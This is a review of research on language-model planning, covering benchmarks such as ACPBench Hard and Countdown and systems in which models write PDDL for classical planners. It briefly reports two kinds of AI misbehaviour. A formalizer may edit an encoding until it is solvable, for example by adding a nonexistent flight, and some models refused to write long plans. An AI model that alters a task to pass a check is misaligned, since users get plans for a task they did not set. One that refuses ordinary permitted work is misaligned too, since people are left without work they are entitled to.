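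Even when tasks are scored separately, one score can reflect several skills. On validation, o1-preview did much worse than the smaller o1-mini, which scored 78%. But 86% of o1-preview's wrong answers were off by exactly one step, so it may often have found the faulty action and miscounted its position. Scores also depend on how well a model reads the problem description. DeepSeek V3 averaged 39% with the English descriptions, 44% with PDDL and 47% with both.

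These models date from 2024 and 2025. Kokel and colleagues limited most answers to 1,000 tokens. That limit may have hurt models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1, which scored only 5% on applicability.

### Evidence for two planning abilities

The eight skills could all depend on one general ability, with some questions simply harder than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

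p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. With two abilities that are both necessary, the formula becomes

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

If a model has a 90% chance on the first factor and a 20% chance on the second, its overall chance is 18%. Improving only on the first can raise that to at most 20%.

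The researchers gave ACPBench Hard to 11 open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. The models answered directly and after written reasoning, and most also answered with files for tracking a search. The formula with two necessary abilities fit the answers best when the comparison penalised extra complexity. Versions with three or four abilities predicted withheld answers slightly better, so two is a useful simplification rather than an exact count.

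Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. *Operational reasoning* means working out what is possible now and what an action changes, and it matters most for applicability, progression and validation. *Structural enumeration* means working out everything that could happen from a given state, and it matters most for landmarks and the two kinds of reachability. Larger models and written reasoning improved operational reasoning but had little effect on structural enumeration.

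They then investigated where the second ability fails. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the facts that could become true, its reachability score rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35.4%, mostly because the programs incorrectly described or searched the problem.

Huang and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, but not proprietary systems such as GPT-5.5. Scores on structural enumeration may not stay flat in stronger models, since o1-preview scored about twice as high as GPT-4o on both landmarks and reachability in *ACPBench Hard*. Their analysis also covers only questions derived from PDDL, so it doesn't show which ability limits a model when it plans trips or meetings.

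### The Countdown game

Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan (2025), in *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging*, propose a benchmark with short English rules and an exact check. They criticise both of the usual alternatives, arguing that travel tasks are loosely defined and hard to formalise and verify, and that the International Planning Competition domains were designed to challenge the weaknesses of existing planners.

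Both criticisms are too broad. The first doesn't apply to NATURAL PLAN's trips, which a program can check against six conditions. The second applies only to some competition domains, those that target planners' weaknesses. Gripper, for example, is easy but has many equivalent states, which slow down planners that search forward. Other domains, such as Airport, came from real applications.

In Countdown, the player receives a list of numbers and a target. Each step combines two numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the result replaces them. The player has to use every number and end with the target. For example, a player can make 51 from 4, 5, 7 and 8 in three steps:

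- 8 × 5 = 40, which leaves 4, 7 and 40
- 4 + 7 = 11, which leaves 11 and 40
- 11 + 40 = 51

Unlike calendar scheduling, the game has a changing state, because each step changes which numbers are available. Its plans, like trip plans, have a known length, which is n − 1 steps for n numbers. A program can check an answer by repeating the arithmetic and can generate as many new puzzles as researchers need.

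The researchers proved that the game is NP-complete. The number of possible sequences of steps also grows quickly. Any two numbers can give at most six different results, so a game that starts with four numbers has at most 3,888 sequences, while one that starts with ten has up to about 26 quadrillion.

The tests ran 2024 versions of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek on puzzles with four to ten numbers. The models either answered at once, reasoned in writing first, or used Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several partial solutions. With five attempts per puzzle, the best combination of model and method solved 40% of the puzzles with four numbers, and every combination solved less than 10% of the larger ones. Another method, AutoToS, did best overall. It has a language model write one search program, which then solves all the puzzles without the model.

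The researchers also compared their four-number puzzles with published ones from the 24 Game, a version of Countdown in which the target is always 24. These are the scores with Tree of Thoughts and five attempts:

| | Published 24 Game puzzles | New Countdown puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 83% | 28% |
| Llama | 90% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 77% | 20% |

They suspect the models had seen the published puzzles in training, because the puzzles came from a public website. This is plausible, but the new puzzles also have different targets, which may make them harder.

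A Countdown score also mixes skills, since a model needs both arithmetic and search, and wrongly formatted answers were among the three most common kinds of error. The benchmark still required people who know planning to write a PDDL version so that a planner could attempt the same puzzles, and a person had to check that version. Zheng and colleagues' complaint about impractical scenarios applies to Countdown at least as much as to Blocksworld.

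## Letting language models write the formal encoding

Zheng and colleagues avoided the need for PDDL experts by doing without PDDL. A language model can also write the PDDL. The user describes a task in English, the model turns the description into a domain or a problem, and a planner searches for a plan. If the parser rejects the file or the planner finds no plan, the model receives the error message, corrects the file and tries again. Researchers call a model in this role a *formalizer*. The user doesn't need to know PDDL, and the planner still guarantees that the plan is valid under the encoding. It doesn't guarantee that the encoding is correct, and a formalizer can omit the flight condition from the trip domain as easily as a person can.

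### Writing the goal, the problem or the domain

Formalizers differ in how much of the encoding they write. In the Florence trip, the goal is only three `visited` facts. The whole problem also includes the cities, days, flights and permitted stays, while the domain contains the predicates and the three actions. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (2025), a survey, groups systems similarly, by whether they write problems, domains or both.

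If the domain already exists, the formalizer works with a fixed vocabulary. A program can check that the domain defines every predicate used in the new problem and that each has the right number of arguments. A mistake affects only that problem.

A formalizer that writes the domain has to choose the vocabulary and decide what each action requires and changes. People seldom spell out these requirements and effects in English because their listeners already know them. A mistake in the domain affects every problem that uses it. It is also harder to detect, because two correct domains can have different predicates and actions, so a program cannot simply compare a new domain with a stored one. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, write that generating domains from English "remains an open problem", and that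 the results are often syntactically correct but wrong in meaning.

### Ninety goals for testing video games

Having a language model write only the goal is useful when the rest of the encoding already exists. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) describes such a case at Filuta AI, which has used planners to test video games. An expert writes one domain for a game and changes it only after a major update. A program extracts the starting state from the game, so each of several hundred tests needs only a new goal.

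Employees of the company wrote 90 goals in ordinary English for eight domains, four from the International Planning Competition and four based on video games. More than half of the goals came from people who had never modelled anything in PDDL or seen the domains. The researchers balanced the set so that 45 goals could be expressed in PDDL with the given domain and objects and 45 could not. A model had to write each goal in PDDL or reply that it could not be expressed.

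The domain for a shooting game can express the goal "Eliminate bot b1" but not "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun." Other inexpressible goals require something to happen within ten seconds, or require proof that a player can't put two buildings in the same place. "Build an army of 5 tanks" counts as inexpressible because "tank" is deliberately ambiguous.

Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2025, gave correct answers for 92% to 96% of the goals. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. Only one answer contained invalid syntax. The most common mistake was writing a formal goal for a request that could not be expressed as one, which happened in 18 of 270 cases across the six models. This mistake matters more than a wrong refusal because the planner may then find a valid plan for a test that nobody asked for. The models made it much more often until the prompt included a list of reasons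 why a goal might be inexpressible.

All 45 inexpressible goals come from the game domains. Whether a goal is expressible depends on what the expert included in the domain. If the domain recorded which weapon eliminated each bot, a model could express the shotgun goal. Deciding what counts as expressible also takes judgement. The set lists "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as expressible, although a PDDL goal can only require the 40,000 resources, and speed needs a separate instruction to minimise time.

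Balyo and colleagues conclude that language models can take over writing the goals but, arguably, not yet the domains. A PDDL expert still had to review every goal in the experiment that differed from the stored answers, because the same goal can be written in several ways.

### A pipeline that writes everything

La Malfa and colleagues had language models write both the domain and the problem without human help. One model, the orchestrator, first rewrites the English request as a structured list of the environment, the agents, their goals and their constraints. It then uses this list to write the PDDL, which a planner such as Fast Downward tries to solve.

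The orchestrator reads the planner's log and the validator's messages and chooses the next step. It can use a prepared prompt for a known fault, such as invalid syntax, events in the wrong order or a PDDL feature that the planner lacks, or it can write a new prompt. The system runs for at most four rounds, and a final step translates the plan back into English. Without the new prompts, the success rate hardly changed, but Gemini-2.5-flash needed an average of 2.8 rounds on PlanBench instead of 2.2.

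The table shows how often two newer models succeeded alone and with the pipeline:

| | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with pipeline | Gemini-3-flash alone | Gemini-3-flash with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench: Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| PlanBench: Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| PlanBench: Blocksworld with misleading names | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| PlanBench: Logistics with disguised names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
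| NATURAL PLAN: calendars | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| NATURAL PLAN: meetings | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| NATURAL PLAN: trips | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

GPT-5.4 improved greatly on PlanBench with the planner, while Gemini-3-flash had almost no room to improve. GPT-5.4's low scores without the planner are surprising, because the older GPT-5 solved much larger tasks unaided in the experiments by Corrêa and colleagues. Differences in how long the models reasoned may explain some of this gap. On NATURAL PLAN, the planner had little searching to do, and it could not correct a misunderstanding that GPT-5.4 had written into its encoding of the trips.

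PlanBench is also a favourable test for a formalizer, because its English prompts already contain the expert's encoding decisions and GPT-5.4 only had to translate them back into PDDL. The perfect scores therefore show that a current model can handle the notation, but not that it can make those decisions itself.

Having a model write PDDL can even lower its success rate, since a model that can solve a task directly may still fail to describe it formally. La Malfa and colleagues also tested models on Sokoban puzzles that require pushing a box along a corridor of 90 to 100 squares. The pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from about 13% to 34%, but it lowered Gemini-2.5-flash's from 78% to 20% and Gemini-3-flash's from 76% to 68%.

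### Solvable problems that describe the wrong task

The goal for the four blocks in the first section was A on B and B on C. If a formalizer reverses both facts, writing `(on b a)` and `(on c b)`, the file is still valid PDDL. The planner will build the tower upside down, and VAL will accept the plan.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) detects such errors by comparing the generated problem with a correct one. Comparing the text would be too strict, because a correct problem may name the blocks differently or list the facts in another order. A goal can also include redundant facts. If there are only three blocks, a goal of A on B and B on C already implies that C is on the table, so a formalizer may add `(on-table c)` or leave it out. With a fourth block D, adding that fact would change the task, because it would rule out putting C on D.

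The test therefore has three steps:

1. A program turns each problem into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact. Edges connect each fact to the objects it mentions and record their order.
2. The program adds every fact that must be true in all reachable states that satisfy the goal.
3. It looks for a one-to-one matching between the objects of the two problems that makes the graphs identical.

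Some requests, such as "make a tower of height 3", don't specify which objects to use. For these, the program compares the starting states and the goals separately, so it accepts any three blocks.

Zuo and colleagues proved that the test accepts a problem exactly when it is equivalent to the correct one. But the second step is difficult in general, because showing that a fact holds in every reachable goal state can take as much search as planning itself. They found fast methods for three domains, Blocksworld, Gripper and a simplified version of Floor Tile, and an expert would have to work out another for each new domain. A program assembled the benchmark's 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and PDDL problems from handwritten templates.

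Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote in 2024, 96.1% could be parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the correct problem. A check for solvability alone would have missed almost all the errors. Some errors were minor, however. Models often gave objects types, as many published versions of these domains do, although the domain in the prompt had none. Ignoring types raised scores considerably.

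*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux et al., 2025) tested 20 models of the same period on part of this benchmark. The best model wrote an equivalent problem about 32% of the time. The models also had to write single actions, and the Llama models often failed by writing `:preconditions` instead of `:precondition`.

Newer models can still write a problem file that passes automatic checks but encodes the wrong problem. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) accepted a problem only if it parsed, fitted the given domain, led to a plan that VAL confirmed, and matched the English description according to a language model. Problems often passed these checks, but their agreement with the reference problems varied much more, especially for tasks with numbers and durations. Most of the experiments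 used GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. Not every disagreement is an error, because outside the domains that Planetarium supports, the researchers could only compare the listed facts. A harmless extra `(on-table c)` would therefore count as a mismatch.

### Repairing a problem until it is solvable

Error messages from a planner help find omissions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, describe a delivery problem in which the formalizer listed the package, the truck and the destination but omitted the road between two locations. The file parses, but the truck cannot move. The model uses the planner's failure to find the missing fact and repairs the file by adding one line.

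NL-PDDL-Bench covers 13 domains. The model receives the domain and writes only the problem, using a template-generated English description. The researchers started with about 1.7 million pairs of descriptions and problems and kept the roughly 460,000 whose problems Fast Downward could solve.

Training on such pairs helped Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, much more than repair did. Before training, 76.3% of the problems it wrote could be parsed, and the planner solved 9.7% of those. After training, the planner solved 80.1% of the problems that parsed, and up to five rounds of repair raised this only to 80.7%. GPT-OSS-20B got worse with training, falling from 37.5% to 29.7%, and repair brought it back to 37.6%.

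The rates at which plans matched the reference plans are harder to interpret. For the trained Llama model with repair, the reported match rate is 81.2% of all problems. But only 84.9% of the problems the model wrote could be parsed, and the planner solved 80.7% of those, or about 69% of the total. If every reference problem has a solution, the match rate cannot exceed 69% under the printed definitions, so a definition or a figure must be wrong.

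Repairing an encoding until it becomes solvable can also change the task. Suppose a traveller asks for a trip that the available flights don't allow. The correct encoding has no solution, but a formalizer that keeps editing until the planner succeeds may add an unavailable flight from Helsinki to Florence. Jiang and colleagues instruct the model to preserve the meaning of the task, but neither the parser nor the planner can check whether it did. Their benchmark can't measure this mistake because it contains only solvable problems.

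### Executing the plan in a reference environment

NL-pddlgym, the benchmark that *PDDLCoder* introduced in August 2026, tests the generated PDDL by running the resulting plan in a simulated environment, not by comparing the PDDL with a reference. The environment is based on a correct domain that the formalizer has not seen. The plan succeeds if every action is possible and the goal holds at the end. This lets a formalizer choose its own predicates, so the test works even when the model writes the domain.

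The benchmark has 711 problems in 23 domains. Each description explains the setting, names the actions and lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. It omits predicates, preconditions and effects, so the formalizer has to make more of the decisions an expert would otherwise make than it does on PlanBench. The formalizer's actions may have different parameters from those in the environment, so a language model converts the plan into the expected form. In a test of this conversion on correct plans, 98.1% still worked afterwards.

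PDDLCoder works much like a programming assistant. It can create and edit files, check syntax, run a planner and get a critic's feedback on the plan, in any order, for up to 50 steps. The critic is another language-model prompt that includes the English description and the plan but not the PDDL. The table shows results on 106 problems from four domains set aside for testing. All systems used DeepSeek v4 Flash.

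| | No valid PDDL | No plan found | Plan failed | Plan worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the critic | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| The same tools in a fixed order | 19 | 2 | 25 | 60 |
| NL2Plan, an earlier formalizer | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| VML_PDDL, an earlier formalizer | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 |
| Direct planning with written reasoning | – | – | 27 | 79 |

The paper reports the 95 successes as 89.6%. Each system ran once, and the researchers had to adapt the earlier formalizers, so small differences between systems mean little.

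Without the critic, PDDLCoder did slightly worse than the same model planning directly. Most of the loss came from Ring and Peg, a new domain in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs. The description doesn't mention that the arm cannot pick up a ring that is underneath another. DeepSeek solved 96.7% of these problems when it planned directly, so it could evidently apply this rule without being told. When it wrote PDDL, its success rate was 40% without the critic and 93.3% with it. A typical fault without the critic was a plan that moved a ring from underneath another. Like the people in the study by Shah and colleagues, the model left out a constraint and then identified it from a faulty plan.

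The formal encoding was most useful for large problems. Direct planning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, sometimes because the model refused to write the plan, whereas PDDLCoder solved the largest problem in the test. The results also depended heavily on the language model. The system solved 65 problems with Gemma 4 31B and none with Llama 4 Scout.

### Comparing plans in both directions

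A generated domain can be wrong even if its plan works in the reference environment. For example, the trip domain without the flight condition allows two itineraries. If the planner happens to return Helsinki, Barcelona, Florence, the plan succeeds and the error goes unnoticed.

Oswald and colleagues look at many plans and check them in both directions. Let P be a set of plans from the reference domain and P′ a set from the generated one. For each problem, the score is

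½ × (share of P valid in the generated domain + share of P′ valid in the reference domain)

In the trip example, the domain that lacks the flight condition still accepts the one correct itinerary, so the first share is 1. The domain allows two itineraries, but only one is possible in reality, so the second share is ½ and the score is 0.75. A low first share suggests that a domain is too strict, and a low second share suggests that it is too permissive. A domain that made every flight arrive the next day would allow no itinerary and score 0.

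With GPT-5-mini and repeated feedback, their system produced a correct version of every test domain at least once. That is promising, but a user with a new activity would not know which attempt was correct. The researchers could tell because they had built the reference domains by hand. Some of the feedback also came from example problems and plans known to work in those domains.

### The work that people still did

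The studies differ in how much the language model had to write, but in all of them people had prepared something that contained the correct answer or a way to recognise it:

| | Written by the model | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|
| Balyo and colleagues | Goal | Domain, reference goals and an expert's review |
| Zuo and colleagues | Problem | Domain, templates and an equivalence test for each domain |
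| Jiang and colleagues | Problem | Domains, problem generators and templates |
| La Malfa and colleagues, on PlanBench | Domain and problem | English rules taken from an expert's domain |
| *PDDLCoder* | Domain and problem | All 23 domain descriptions, action names and reference environments |
| Oswald and colleagues | Domain | Descriptions of the actions, a reference domain and example plans |

Most of this work is for the evaluation. Someone who only wants a plan could skip it, but would then have no independent way to know whether the encoding is right.

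Knowledge engineers Vallati, Barták and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Knowledge Engineering for Planning and Scheduling in the LLM Era*, which looks at how people develop planning models for safety-related applications. They found that language models can help to collect and formulate knowledge, but that human expertise in the application and external validators "remain indispensable". The group has a professional stake in this conclusion, which also predates PDDLCoder. Newer results still mostly support it, because systems improved when a program or a critic checked their work, and researchers needed reference domains to measure the improvement.

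Vyas and colleagues see language models as co-pilots that write a nearly correct draft for an expert to refine. Their evidence is that generated actions closely resemble the correct ones. They measure this as

similarity = 1 − (number of differing preconditions and effects) / (number of all preconditions and effects in either version)

The `fly` action has four preconditions and two effects, so a draft that omitted the flight condition would score 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The draft would save the expert some typing, but the expert would still have to notice the missing line, which was already the difficult part.

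A domain at least needs to be reviewed only once. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from asking language models for individual plans to using them when building a solver. If a model writes a delivery domain and an expert corrects it, a planner can use the corrected domain for every later delivery without further input from either.

### New benchmark domains and who could certify them

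Formalizers could also write domains for future competitions. The system in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), one of the latest, checks each action and the resulting plans before accepting a domain. The amount of further checking a benchmark needs depends on its purpose.

If researchers only want to compare planners, a generated domain doesn't have to be faithful to anything. A faulty description of an airport is still a well-defined planning task, and every planner gets the same one. Hoffmann and colleagues admitted that they might as well have invented their pipeline domain. A program could confirm that the problems have solutions, and once someone had supplied a generator, the method of Torralba and colleagues could adjust their difficulty. The organisers would still have to judge whether the domain was interesting and new. Novelty is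 a concern because the models that Zuo and colleagues tested tended to reproduce familiar versions of a domain even when the prompt contained a different one.

If a benchmark claims to represent a real activity, or pairs the PDDL with an English description, someone also has to confirm that the encoding matches the activity. The two-way comparison of plans needs a reference domain to do this, and NL-pddlgym needs a reference environment. For a new activity, someone has to create that reference first, which is the work the formalizer was meant to save.

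A second language model could act as the certifier, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. A critic that counted travel days as GPT-5-mini does would approve a trip encoding containing that error. Critics also vary in quality. With Gemma 4 31B in both roles, PDDLCoder produced plans for 96 of the 106 problems, and 31 of those plans failed in the environment, often because the critic had missed the fault.

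*Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) studies language models that simplify detailed domains. Human experts reviewed every result after the automatic checks. The researchers considered this review essential because a domain can have more than one correct simplification and the models chose their own names for actions and predicates.

Someone who knows the activity would therefore have to certify a new domain, probably with help from someone who reads PDDL. They could use the accuracy check by McCluskey and colleagues, which translates each action back into ordinary language. A language model can do the translation, so the person who knows the airport or the hospital may not need to learn the notation. But that person still has to think of any conditions missing from the encoding.
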